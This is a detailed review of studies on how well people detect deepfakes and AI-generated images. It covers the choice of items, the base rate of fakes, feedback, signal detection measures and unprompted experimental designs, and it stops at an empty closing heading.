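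Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra (2021), in *Fooled twice*, concluded that people cannot reliably detect deepfakes, even when researchers raise their awareness or pay them for accuracy. Each participant judged 16 videos, eight authentic and eight deepfakes, from a pool of 3,000 deepfakes and their originals. Their results are closer to those of Groh and colleagues than the two studies' conclusions suggest. Both studies found that people tend to take deepfakes for real, and Groh and colleagues' paid participants identified only 57% of the deepfakes, compared with 75% of the real clips.

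Korshunov and Marcel (2020) hand-picked 60 deepfakes and 60 originals for *Deepfake detection: humans vs. machines*. According to *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?*, people detected 24% of the high-quality deepfakes and 71% of the lower-quality ones. Depending on the clips chosen, a researcher can therefore use the same collection to support a claim that deepfakes fool most people or that most people spot them.

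Groh and colleagues also tested the program that won the contest. It was right about 65% of the contest's 4,000 test videos but 80% of the 50 they drew from that set. The program was the same in both tests, so the difference must come from the clips. A random draw of 50 would produce a gap that large only about once in 50 tries, so chance may not be the only reason these clips were easier.

### Items as a sample

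Researchers usually treat participants as a sample from a larger population and report how far the result might move with different people. The items are also a sample, from all the fakes the researchers could have shown, and the result might move with different items too. If accuracy varies between people and between fakes, the uncertainty in the average hit rate is roughly:

variance of the average ≈ σ²(fakes) / k + σ²(people) / n + σ²(rest) / (k × n)

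Here k is the number of fakes, n is the number of people, and each σ² measures how much accuracy varies for that reason. The "rest" is whatever else makes one person's answer to one fake unpredictable. The square root of the total is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one.

Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across fakes and the same across people. The figure for fakes is plausible given the range Kamali and colleagues found. With 8 fakes and 200 people, the standard error of average accuracy is about 5.5 points. Testing 400 people instead lowers it only to 5.4, while showing 16 fakes lowers it to 4.0. Even if the whole population took part, two researchers who each drew eight fakes at random would get averages at least ten points apart almost one time in five.

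An interval that accounts only for the participants can therefore be narrow and still be wrong about fakes in general. Kim and Kim reduce this problem by drawing portraits at random from a large pool. Researchers can also use a statistical model that treats both people and items as samples. Groh and colleagues instead gave each clip its own term in their model, which works well for comparing two conditions on the same clips, such as upright and upside-down faces, but does not show how people would do on other clips.

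Drawing items at random works only if the researchers describe the collection they drew from. Of Groh and colleagues' 50 clips, 14 were grainy, blurry or dark. The paid participants' average answer was right on eight of these 14 and on 29 of the other 36. Leaving out the poor footage would have raised the score, and using footage from old phones would probably have lowered it.

### How scores expire

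*People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, which Das published for the research group Epoch AI, reports that US adults identified images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. Das describes 54% as close to chance. If people saw one image at a time and the figure is a hit rate, that is true only if they also called about half of the real photographs AI-made. If they had called 35% of the real photographs AI-made, as Cooke and colleagues' participants did, a hit rate of 54% would give a d′ of about 0.5.

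In *What you see is not what you get anymore*, Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025) also found that newer generators made the task harder for participants judging landscapes, buildings and interiors. *Can You Trust What You See?* reports a substantial drop in detection for images from the more advanced models.

Faces from the newest generator are not always the hardest to detect. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, assigned each of 524 people to one of five generators and measured their accuracy before and after training. The table gives the scores before training, averaged over the two training groups.

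| Generator | Year | One image at a time | Real and fake side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 2020 | 57% | 62% |
| StyleGAN3 | 2021 | 65% | 67% |
| GRAM-HD | 2023 | 72% | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2024 | 89% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 78% | 85% |

The three oldest generators are GANs, and people found their faces the hardest to identify. The scores for single images rest on only about five fakes and five real photographs per generator, because everyone assigned to a generator saw the same images. But the generators ranked in the same order in the side-by-side test, which used other images, so the ranking is less likely to be an accident of which images were chosen.

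Error rates in Microsoft's quiz also varied by type of generator. PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025) reports that players got 55% of the GAN images wrong, the highest error rate for any type. Microsoft's researchers say the look of a generator's images comes from its training data and caution against attributing it to the architecture.

Training data probably also explains much of the difference between generators in Guo and colleagues' test. Their real photographs came from FFHQ, a collection of portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The standard version of StyleGAN2 was trained on FFHQ, so its fakes imitate the photographs that participants compared them with. GPT-5 was not imitating any particular collection, and its faces often had an idealized look that few Flickr portraits have.

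Das's 54% for models since 2025 therefore doesn't apply to every test of recent images. GPT-5 and Kim and Kim's two generators date from the same period, and people scored 78% and 85% on the faces they produced. Subject matter, prompts and selection could each explain part of the gap. Kim and Kim call their result a time-stamped snapshot. A score is hard to use without the generator's name, and also its date, since a company may update a generator without renaming it.

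### The real items

Real items account for half of most scores, but researchers often describe them in less detail than the fakes. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, training raised the analysts' accuracy by 9 percentage points from 72%. Most of the gain came from real images, on which they improved by 14.2 points.

If real and fake items differ in subject, framing or quality, people can score well without noticing anything artificial. For example, if all the fakes are studio portraits and all the real items are holiday snapshots, people can tell them apart by how professional they look, a clue that is useless outside the test. Researchers try to prevent this by matching the two sets. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) describes how Kim and Kim built their pool from 70 FFHQ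 photographs, using each of the two generators to produce a counterpart of every person. *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022) instead used fakes from a StyleGAN2 model trained on images from the same source as the real photographs.

Real and fake images matched for the people they show may still differ in polish. Kamali and colleagues list glossy skin and photoshoot-like perfection among the signs of AI images, but stock photographs often look like that too. One of their participants wrote that a picture was either AI or a staged photograph, like a film set. Guo and colleagues might have found lower scores for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5 if their real items had been retouched studio portraits. A second set of real photographs would be enough to test this.

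People are more likely to mistake a real item for a fake if it looks odd. Some of the clips in Groh and colleagues' test had distracting objects floating across the screen. The researchers had shown paid participants examples and told them that such objects didn't necessarily indicate a deepfake, but the participants were still 3.5 points less accurate on real clips that had them. They were also 11.3 points more accurate on fakes that had them, probably because the objects made them suspicious of real and fake clips alike. In *Detecting Midjourney-Generated Images*, de Winter, Pfeifer and Dodou (2025) set real but futuristic objects against AI images of familiar ones, reasoning that the strangeness of the real object might outweigh subtle signs that the ordinary one was fake.

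People sometimes judge fakes to be real more often than they judge real items to be real. *Is this real?* lists several studies in which this happened with still faces, including one by Miller and colleagues from 2023, and Kamali and colleagues describe research in which it happened with white faces. A test with such faces can produce a score below 50% even if nobody is guessing. If people call 45% of the fakes and 55% of the real faces fake, they score 45% and their d′ is −0.25. They respond differently to the two sets but tend to mislabel them. The mix of faces also affects scores. Groh and colleagues found that their paid participants were 8.8 points less accurate on clips that included someone with dark skin.

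### Typical fakes and the best fakes

Researchers who want to know how often people notice the AI images they come across should test typical ones. Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes* quotes Matthew Groh, who worked on both the deepfake study and the one with Kamali, as saying that most AI images are not photorealistic. He was describing generators from 2024, and typical images from newer ones may be more realistic.

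Unselected output doesn't represent what people see, though, because people choose which images to post and share. They don't share only the most realistic fakes, either. Kamali and colleagues point out that the widely shared 2023 images of Pope Francis in a designer puffer jacket and of Donald Trump's arrest had distorted hands and faces and impossible shadows. Researchers could instead collect fakes from fact-checkers' archives, but those contain only fakes that somebody recognized.

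When a determined person is trying to deceive a particular target, the best fake matters more than the average one, because a fraudster can generate a hundred images and send one. Producing a convincing fake this way may take little effort. For 21 of Kamali and colleagues' 39 prompts, the best of the new images did at least as well as the one the researchers had originally chosen. But the fraudster would have to know which image was best, and the researchers knew only because participants had judged them all.

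Kamali and colleagues argue that the need for human selection limits anyone who wants to produce convincing fakes in bulk. That limit may be weakening. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, have overtaken young adults at judging Kim and Kim's portraits, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*. A deceiver could have such a model judge thousands of images and keep those it takes for photographs. The selection would be imperfect because programs and people make different mistakes. For example, Korshunov and Marcel's detection programs struggled with deepfakes that people found very easy to spot.

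Images of medium difficulty are the most useful for comparing people or testing whether a lesson helps, since everyone gets the easiest ones right. Kamali and colleagues therefore had good reason, for their purpose, to drop images that people classified with more than 90% accuracy, but the resulting average describes neither typical fakes nor the best ones.

When researchers single out the lowest-scoring item in a small test, its score is probably low partly by chance. Showing the item to new participants gives a fairer estimate. The problem is minor for Kamali and colleagues, who collected about 900 answers per image, but it would be serious in a test where only 20 people judged each one.

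## Experiments with rare fakes, short viewing and divided attention

In most of the tests described so far, about half the items were fake and participants could look for as long as they liked. Someone scrolling through a feed probably sees a smaller share of fakes, glances at each post and may be thinking about something else. Josephs and colleagues changed these conditions one at a time to see how much each mattered.

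### Four changes to one test

Josephs and colleagues used the test of 100 silent face clips mentioned earlier as their baseline. Half the clips were fake, and participants had no time limit and got feedback after every answer. The clips came from an early release of Facebook's deepfake collection. The researchers kept only deepfakes that someone might plausibly share online, discarding those with faults visible from start to finish and those that looked no different from the original.

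Four variations followed, each with different participants. In one, only 20% of the clips were fake. In another, each clip disappeared after two seconds, which was a mild limit because the median answer in the baseline took 2.8 seconds. In a third, nine digits flashed up on the video as a distraction, one every 0.45 seconds, and after judging the clip participants had to report how many were odd. The last used heavily compressed video, which blurs the picture much as a poor connection does.

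Josephs and colleagues report 180 participants per condition. Judging by their total of 913 participants and the details of their statistical tests, about 90 of each 180 appear to have seen ordinary deepfakes and the rest a specially marked version.

| Condition | Fakes called fake | Real clips called fake | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73.3% | 28.1% | 1.29 | −0.01 |
| 20% of clips fake | 54.8% | 16% | 1.19 | 0.48 |
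| Two-second clips | 65.3% | 28% | 1.04 | 0.11 |
| Counting digits | 67.4% | 31% | 1.03 | 0.03 |
| Degraded video | 65.5% | 40% | about 0.65 | −0.08 |

The hit rate fell in every variation, and it fell most when fakes were rare. People were still about as good at telling fakes from real clips, since the drop in d′ from 1.29 to 1.19 is small enough to be chance. But their criterion became stricter. They wanted stronger evidence before they answered "fake", so they missed more fakes and mislabelled fewer real clips.

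Their overall accuracy rose from about 73% to 78% because four-fifths of the clips were now real and they did better on those. A researcher who looked only at overall accuracy would have concluded that rare fakes are easier to deal with.

Counting digits and degraded video lowered sensitivity (d′) and left the criterion roughly unchanged. Two-second clips lowered d′ and raised the criterion slightly. Kamali and colleagues' participants also did worse on AI images when they had only a second to look.

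Compression lowered d′ the most, to about 0.65 when calculated from the group's hit and false-alarm rates. The same calculation gives 1.20 for the baseline instead of 1.29, so the true figure for degraded video is probably slightly higher than 0.65. Josephs and colleagues' table gives 4.57, which must be a misprint, since it would mean near-perfect detection. People called 40% of the genuine degraded clips fake, perhaps because blur and smeared edges resemble the faults of a deepfake. Poor picture quality therefore made genuine footage less credible as well as making fakes harder to spot.

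The distraction had the smallest effect on the hit rate, about six points, but it may have been a weak distraction. If the string of digits ran only once, it lasted about four seconds, and participants could watch the rest of a twelve-second clip undisturbed.

Josephs and colleagues note that the effects may add up when conditions occur together, but they did not test this. If the changes in d′ and the criterion from rare fakes, short clips and counting added up, viewers would catch about 40% of fakes and call about 16% of real clips fake. This is a guess at how well someone might do while browsing if they were still looking for fakes.

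### Marking the fakes

The other half of the participants saw deepfakes that a program had altered to exaggerate their faults, which made the faces ripple and warp. They recognized 95.1% of these in the baseline and 94.9% when only a fifth of the clips were fake, so rarity had almost no effect when the signs were obvious. A shift in the criterion matters most for items the viewer is unsure about.

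A second experiment, with 298 people, tested whether such marks change people's minds. Participants rated a clip, then saw either the exaggerated version or a line of text with the program's verdict, and could revise their rating. The verdicts were always correct. After seeing the exaggerated faces, people still correctly identified only 64.4% of the deepfakes. Josephs and colleagues had left out the easiest deepfakes, which accounts for part of the gap from 95%. Participants also got no feedback, so they never learned that a rippling face always meant a fake.

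### Majority verdicts

Josephs and colleagues planned for about 15 viewers per clip and also looked at the answer that most viewers gave for each one. This majority answer was right for 84% of clips in the baseline, 82% when fakes were rare, 82% with two-second clips, 80% with counting and 72% with degraded video.

Majority verdicts hold up better than individual ones because they change only when the share of viewers who are right crosses 50%. Suppose 80% of viewers spot a certain deepfake in the baseline and 70% spot it while counting digits. The share who miss it rises from 20% to 30%, but the majority still calls it fake. The majority verdict changes only for clips that already divided viewers almost evenly. Compression probably did more harm because it took evidence away from every viewer at once, so their mistakes had the same cause and did not cancel out.

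The 82% for rare fakes is only slightly above the roughly 80% that a panel would have scored by calling every clip real, if the clips kept the mix of one fake to four real ones. The average hit rate was 54.8%, so there were probably many deepfakes that most viewers missed.

Pooling answers also helps only when people have some skill at the task. According to PsyPost's *Why most people fail to spot AI generated faces*, researchers simulated group decisions about AI faces. Combining the answers of eight "super-recognizers", who are exceptionally good with faces, raised accuracy significantly, but combining ordinary participants' answers did not.

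### The low-prevalence effect

Psychologists knew before deepfakes existed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They have studied this low-prevalence effect mostly in visual search, where a person looks for something such as a weapon in a suitcase or a tumour in an X-ray. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in one simulated baggage task, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets people missed.

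The effect also appears in clinics. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 breast images with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer did not become noticeably more common. Six radiologists later judged the same 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers during routine screening than in the session. The two settings probably differed in other ways too, such as time pressure.

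*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a base rate of 1% to 30% and one of 40% to 60%. At the lower rates, the criterion rose by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, while d′ showed no reliable change. Josephs and colleagues found a comparable shift for rare deepfakes, 1.66 on a similar scale. The pooled average may be too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, a common sign of publication bias.

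A higher criterion may not fully explain why people miss rare fakes. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies of X-ray baggage screening in which people looked at fewer objects in each bag when threats were rare. Someone judging a video could similarly answer before a flaw in the face appears.

Rarity does not always make people miss more targets. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices did not miss more of the rarer lesions, possibly because the task was easy. That explanation would fit Josephs and colleagues' finding that people spotted exaggerated faces however rare they were.

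Phishing emails are probably the closest everyday parallel to deepfakes, because both are fakes mixed in with many genuine items. The security company Kaspersky describes an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails each participant handled carried malware. The rarer the attacks were, the harder they were to spot. But the experiment had only 33 participants, all students, and each handled 300 emails, so anyone at the 1% rate saw just three attacks. If the groups were equal in size, the result for that rate is based on about 33 attacks.

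Many phishing experiments still use an even split of phishing and legitimate emails. For *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), each participant sorted 84 phishing emails and 85 legitimate ones. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* lists its even split as a limitation and explains that a realistic rate of phishing would require people to assess far more emails. Scores from such tests may therefore overstate how many attacks people would catch at work.

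### Political speeches and the opposite result

A larger experiment with deepfakes found a shift in the other direction. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, asked 1,006 people to judge 20 speeches by Donald Trump or Joe Biden. Each speech appeared as a transcript, a silent video, a sound recording or a video with sound. The fabricated speeches had computer-generated voices. The researchers randomly assigned each person to receive either 4 or 16 fabricated speeches. They did not tell people how many were fabricated and gave no feedback until the end.

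Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups. But the people who saw 16 fabricated speeches were 7.2 percentage points more accurate on real speeches and 5.8 points less accurate on fabricated ones, so the group that saw more fakes answered "real" more readily. Hits and false alarms fell by similar amounts, which suggests that the criterion changed and d′ changed little.

Josephs and colleagues' participants caught a far smaller share of deepfakes when deepfakes were rare, while Groh and colleagues' participants caught a slightly larger share. The effect in Groh and colleagues' study was less than half the gap in accuracy between transcripts (about 58%) and videos with sound (about 74%).

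### Whether feedback explains the difference

The most likely explanation is feedback. Josephs and colleagues told participants after every answer whether they were right, so people could learn within a few dozen clips that most were real. Groh and colleagues' participants had no way to check their impressions, so someone who had answered "fake" ten times in a row might well have begun to doubt those answers and judged the next few clips real.

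Psychologists have seen the same thing in simpler tasks. *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) describes an experiment in which people sorted coloured patches into blue and purple. As blue patches became rare, people began to call ambiguous ones blue. This widening of a category as its members become scarce is called prevalence-induced concept change. When people got feedback after each answer, they instead became more reluctant to say "blue".

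Kosovicheva and colleagues tested the role of feedback in a more realistic task. Drivers watched third-of-a-second clips of real roads and reported whether there was a hazard. Each experiment had 16 participants, and each participant was shown hazards in 50% of the clips on one day and 4% on another.

| Feedback | Hazards missed at 50% | Hazards missed at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| After every answer | 18.2% | 39.7% |
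| Only after a missed hazard | 16.1% | 25.6% |
| None after single answers | 23.6% | 26.6% |

Without feedback after each answer, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance, even though the instructions said that hazards would be rare. Being told this evidently affected people much less than learning it from experience, so Groh and colleagues might have found much the same result if they had told people the rate. In another of the road experiments, half the participants read a warning that people often miss rare events and should look out for them, but they missed about as many hazards as the rest.

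The closest parallel to the two deepfake experiments is *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022). People using a phone app judged whether pictures showed skin cancer or a harmless mole, in sets of 80. Cancer appeared in 20% or 50% of the pictures, and the app either told people whether they were right or gave no feedback. With feedback, people became clearly more reluctant to answer "cancer" at the lower rate. Without it, the criterion, which measures this reluctance, moved slightly the other way, from 0.34 to 0.31, which could be chance.

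*You shall not pass*, a study of identity checks, combined three levels of feedback with three base rates of fake IDs and also concluded that feedback magnifies the shift in criterion. Caruso and colleagues found that, across visual search in general, the criterion moved more in experiments that gave feedback after every answer than in those that gave none.

These results explain why Groh and colleagues did not find a low-prevalence effect. They explain the reversal less well, since neither the road hazards nor the skin pictures produced a reliable reversal. Groh and colleagues had many more participants than the road experiments and compared 20% with 80%, a wider gap than 20% with 50%, so they may have detected a shift that the other researchers missed.

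Feedback also does more than reveal the base rate. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) had 110 people judge 40 videos, half of them fake, and then judge the same videos again. Participants saw the correct answer after each judgement. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0% because they missed fewer fakes, while false alarms did not change. Feedback in an evenly split test thus did not make people lean towards "real". The gain was small given that participants had already seen the answer to every video.

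*Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* reports a finding that doesn't quite fit the others. People who saw mostly true or mostly false headlines made more mistakes, and faster ones, on whichever type was rarer. This is the low-prevalence pattern, but in a task closer to judging Groh and colleagues' speeches than to judging skin pictures. The researchers' explanation is that people learn from the mix they see. Headlines may allow such learning without feedback because readers can often recognize a false claim from general knowledge, whereas most people have no independent way to check whether a voice is synthetic. Another difference is that participants judged whether headlines were true, and a true headline can be AI-written.

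None of these studies varied both feedback and the base rate with deepfakes. Josephs and colleagues showed each person 100 silent clips of unknown actors, while Groh and colleagues used 20 speeches by two presidents. The material and length could therefore also have contributed to the difference. Repeating Groh and colleagues' experiment with feedback for half the participants would settle much of the question.

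The answer matters because people seldom get immediate feedback in daily life, and someone who takes a deepfake for real may never find out. *When experience does not promote expertise* points out that the same is true of security work, since nobody would need a human to check an ID if someone already knew whether it was fake. Caruso and colleagues warn that experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate the low-prevalence effect for such settings. The drop to 54.8% may therefore overstate how much rarity alone harms the performance of people who are browsing.

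But the radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues showed the effect in routine work, without being told after each image whether they were right. They knew from long experience that cancer is rare. People who have seen thousands of genuine videos may similarly expect fakes to be rare. If so, the feedback in Josephs and colleagues' test would have produced in minutes an expectation that ordinary viewing produces over years.

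Feedback can also have lasting effects. In Wolfe's study, after a set with feedback in which half the cases were cancer, people were more likely to answer "cancer" in their next set. The time between sets made no significant difference. A deepfake quiz with instant feedback in which half the items are fake might leave players too suspicious of an ordinary feed, at least for a while.

### The arithmetic of rarity

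Rarity would matter even if viewers behaved exactly the same, because it changes how much a "fake" verdict is worth. Let p be the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. Then:

share of "fake" verdicts that are right = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

The numerator is the share of all items that are fake and called fake. The second term in the denominator is the share that are real but called fake, which grows as the proportion of real items rises. The table uses Josephs and colleagues' baseline rates (H = 0.733, F = 0.281).

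| Base rate | "Fake" verdicts that are right | Overall accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "real" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 73% | 50% |
| 20% | 39% | 72% | 80% |
| 1% | 2.6% | 72% | 99% |

If 1% of 10,000 videos are fake, the viewer catches 73 of the 100 fakes but also calls 2,782 of the 9,900 genuine videos fake. The viewer's "real" verdicts are right 99.6% of the time, but a viewer who knew only the base rate could already be 99% sure that a video was real. Someone who calls every video real is right 99% of the time but misses every fake, so overall accuracy does not measure protection when fakes are rare.

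The calculation assumes that people keep the same criterion at every base rate, but in the experiment they did not. When a fifth of the clips were fake, Josephs and colleagues' participants called only 16% of the real ones fake. As a result, about 46% of their "fake" verdicts were right, rather than the calculated 39%, but they also detected a smaller share of the fakes.

Signal detection theory also gives the criterion that produces the most correct answers, if the bell curves have equal width:

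best criterion = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

Here ln is the natural logarithm. At a base rate of 50% the best criterion is 0. At 20%, with a d′ of 1.29, it is about 1.07. The participants moved to only 0.48, less than halfway, so they were still too ready to answer "fake" if their aim was to be right as often as possible. At 1% the best criterion is about 3.6, and a viewer with the same d′ who adopted it would almost never answer "fake" and would catch fewer than one fake in 500.

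This formula treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they seldom are. If missing a fake does more harm than doubting a genuine item, (1 − p)/p should be divided by the ratio of the two harms. At a 1% base rate, a criterion of 0 is best when a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm. That could be reasonable for a bank employee about to transfer a large sum on the strength of a video call, but probably not for someone watching holiday clips. When almost everything in a feed is genuine, a sensible viewer may therefore miss many of the rare fakes, so a high miss rate is not in itself evidence of gullibility.

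Suppose a viewer between these extremes has a d′ of 1.2 and a criterion that has risen to 1.2, in a feed where 1% of videos are fake. The viewer calls about 3.6% of the real videos fake, and a "fake" verdict is right about 7% of the time, nearly three times as often as with the baseline rates. The trade-off is that the viewer catches only about 27% of the fakes.

### Lower base rates and longer sessions

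None of these deepfake experiments had a base rate below 20%, so they reveal little about a feed where, say, one video in a thousand is fake. Studies of other rare targets have used somewhat lower rates. In most of the comparisons that Caruso and colleagues pooled, the lower base rate was between 2% and 5%. They excluded rates below 1%, which few researchers have tested.

In an experiment by Kosovicheva and colleagues, drivers missed 36.6% of hazards when hazards appeared in 10% of clips and 56.9% when they appeared in 1%. Each driver saw only five hazards at the 1% rate, so a single miss changed that person's miss rate by 20 percentage points. The increase suggests that miss rates continue to rise as targets become scarcer, but it isn't safe to extrapolate to a rate of one in a thousand, or from road hazards to deepfakes.

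The sessions were also short. Josephs and colleagues designed theirs to last about 15 minutes, and Groh and colleagues' participants judged 20 speeches. Psychologists who study vigilance, the ability to keep watching for infrequent events, have long found that people do worse over extended periods when the events are rarer. A long session might also improve detection if fakes were common enough for people to gradually learn what they look like.

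Measuring detection when fakes are very rare would be laborious but possible. A researcher could show each of 400 people 1,000 clips, one of them fake, and vary the fake from person to person. At Josephs and colleagues' pace, each participant would need two and a half hours. Paying participants $11.25 an hour, as that study did, would cost about $11,000. The new experiment could not estimate any individual's d′, but it would estimate the group's hit rate to within about five percentage points. It would also show whether people who are still looking for fakes after an hour notice one when it appears.

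## Experiments that do not tell participants to look for fakes

People taking a detection test know they are supposed to find fakes, whatever the base rate. In an unprompted design, researchers record what people notice before anyone mentions fakes.

### How the question changes the viewer

Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, tracked the eyes of 40 people watching five-second clips. Half of the clips were real, and the rest came from Veo 3.1, Google's October 2025 video generator. Participants first watched 20 clips and described each in a sentence, then watched 20 others and judged whether each was AI-generated. On the AI clips, their eyes made longer jumps and rested for less time on each spot during the second task. In one AI clip, a stick pops a balloon while, elsewhere, one stick on a rotating stand turns into two. People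 who were just watching looked mostly at the balloon, while those looking for signs of AI spread their gaze more widely and looked more at the stand.

Everyone did the two tasks in the same order, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the change. But it makes sense that people search a picture when they are asked whether it is fake, and a test that includes this question measures how well they search.

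Asking whether a video is fake can also create suspicion that wasn't there before. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) showed some people a genuine clip of the politician Mitt Romney without any warning, then asked at the end of the survey whether it was a deepfake. About 24% agreed that it was, 46% neither agreed nor disagreed, and 30% disagreed. After showing their lesson about viruses, Wegmann and colleagues asked viewers whether someone had digitally altered it. Of those who saw the untouched version, 14% said yes and 39% said they didn't know. It seems unlikely that half of these viewers had been wondering about this during the lesson. More likely, being asked made them consider a possibility they felt unable to rule out.

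Ternovski and colleagues asked their question last because research on written fake news had found that just asking about accuracy changes how people behave. This protects the earlier answers, but the earlier questions may still influence the final answer. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a study of AI art, people tended to think the works they liked were made by humans, and their ratings and guesses about the source were linked whichever they gave first.

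### Guessing what the researchers want

Participants may also work out the purpose of an experiment and answer in a way that helps confirm the hypothesis. Social scientists call this an experimenter demand effect. Kamali and colleagues warn that it may affect studies that ask whether a picture looks like a real photograph or an AI-generated one.

The evidence on demand effects is fairly reassuring. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five survey experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told a random selection of them what the researchers expected to find. The results stayed the same. Even paying people to answer as expected did not reliably change them. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) studied 2,254 people and found that those who learned the hypothesis behaved no differently from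 the rest.

One objection is that online participants may fail to adjust their answers to suit the researchers only because they aren't paying attention. A blog post titled *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) attributes this explanation to a researcher named Sood. If it is right, deepfake studies still have a problem, since people who skim the instructions probably skim the videos too. There is also some evidence that signalling the hypothesis has a small effect. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pooled 252 results from 52 studies in which researchers varied how openly they signalled what they expected. On average, participants moved 0.21 standard deviations towards the hypothesis, though the results differed widely between studies. A shift of that size would raise a 33% rate of reporting something odd to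 about 41%.

But demand effects are only part of the problem with asking about fakes. The experiments on demand effects test whether people comply with a hypothesis once they know it. A question about fakes also changes the task, because even someone who only wants to be right will inspect a face more closely after reading the word "deepfake".

Researchers can check whether participants have guessed a study's purpose by asking them. In *Using deepfakes for experiments in the social sciences*, a classroom pilot, students watched either a lecture or a deepfake version of it and then described the aim of the study in their own words. Some thought it was about social inequality, the subject of the lecture, and others about evaluating teaching. Nobody mentioned the video or suspected that someone had manipulated the instructor. The two groups rated the picture quality nearly the same, and the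 students who saw the deepfake rated it more authentic than the others rated the original.

### Five clips of Tom Cruise

The best-known unprompted experiment on deepfakes, by Lewis and colleagues, had about 360 people in each of three groups. Everyone first watched a one-minute interview with Tom Cruise, to learn how he looked and spoke, and then five clips of him. For two groups, one warned and one not, the fourth clip was a deepfake by the visual-effects artist Chris Ume. The control group saw only genuine clips. The unwarned group and the control group then said whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary, and anyone who said yes picked out the clip or clips and explained why.

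Of the people who saw the deepfake, 32.9% reported something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% of the control group. Lewis and colleagues conclude that people are no more likely to spot something amiss when one of the videos is a deepfake.

The data support a weaker conclusion. The two percentages differ by 1.2 points, but the regression table in the same paper gives a gap of 2.2 points. The 32.9% may be a misprint, because no whole number of people out of 354 gives that figure, while 113 out of 354 gives 31.9%, which fits the table. With either figure, the margin of error on the gap is about seven points in each direction. The deepfake could have led five or six more people in every hundred to report something odd, and the experiment would probably have missed it. Detecting a five-point rise reliably would take about 1,400 people in each group.

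The question was also noisy. A third of the control group found something unusual in genuine interviews, and a strange remark or a bad haircut would count as much as a badly blended jaw. Both groups most often picked the second clip, which was real. The deepfake was the second most common choice among those who saw it, so a few of them may have noticed it. The deepfake also replaced a genuine clip. If some viewers had found that clip odd, removing it would have offset some of the reports that the deepfake caused.

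Younger people and people who already knew about deepfakes reported oddities more often, whichever clips they saw. Lewis and colleagues interpret this as general scepticism rather than skill. That is probably right for age, but among people who knew about deepfakes, those shown a deepfake reported oddities 6.6 percentage points more often than those shown only genuine clips. The margin of error was about 12 points, so the true difference could be zero or quite large.

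The results also come from a single deepfake of one actor, in which he says nothing remarkable. In their study of political speeches, Groh and colleagues cite the Tom Cruise deepfakes on TikTok as unusually realistic examples, made by artists who combine AI with ordinary editing software and trained look-alikes. An experiment with one polished fake can show that such a fake may pass unnoticed, but not how often deepfakes in general do.

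### After a warning

People in the warned group selected every clip they believed to be a deepfake. Only 21.6% picked the deepfake and nothing else. This figure may understate how many people spotted the deepfake, because the scoring counted anyone who also picked a genuine clip as wrong. Since 45% of the group picked more than one clip, the share whose choices included the deepfake is between 21.6% and about 67%.

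The 21.6% success rate is about twice what guessing would have produced. Only 55% of people picked a single clip, and if they had chosen at random, 11% of the whole group would have been right. The chance rate would have been 20% only if everyone had picked one clip. Of the people who did, 39.3% chose the deepfake, while an average of about 15% chose each genuine clip. With roughly 200 people in this subgroup, chance can't plausibly explain the difference.

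If each of these people picked the clip that looked most suspicious, 39.3% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.7. That is a little higher than the roughly 0.5 that Sarfraz and colleagues' participants achieved on silent clips. The estimate leaves out everyone who picked several clips, who may have been less able to tell the videos apart.

Lewis and colleagues note that classifying all five clips correctly is hard. A person who judges each clip correctly 65% of the time would get all five right only 11.6% of the time. A 21.6% success rate on all five corresponds to being right about 74% of the time on each clip, although this somewhat overstates the participants' ability because they knew that at least one clip was fake.

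The warned group had some ability to find the deepfake, while the unwarned group gave little sign of noticing it. It is unclear how much of that difference the warning caused, because the two groups also answered different questions. No warned group watched only genuine clips, so the experiment did not measure how many false accusations the warning produced.

### What comes to mind

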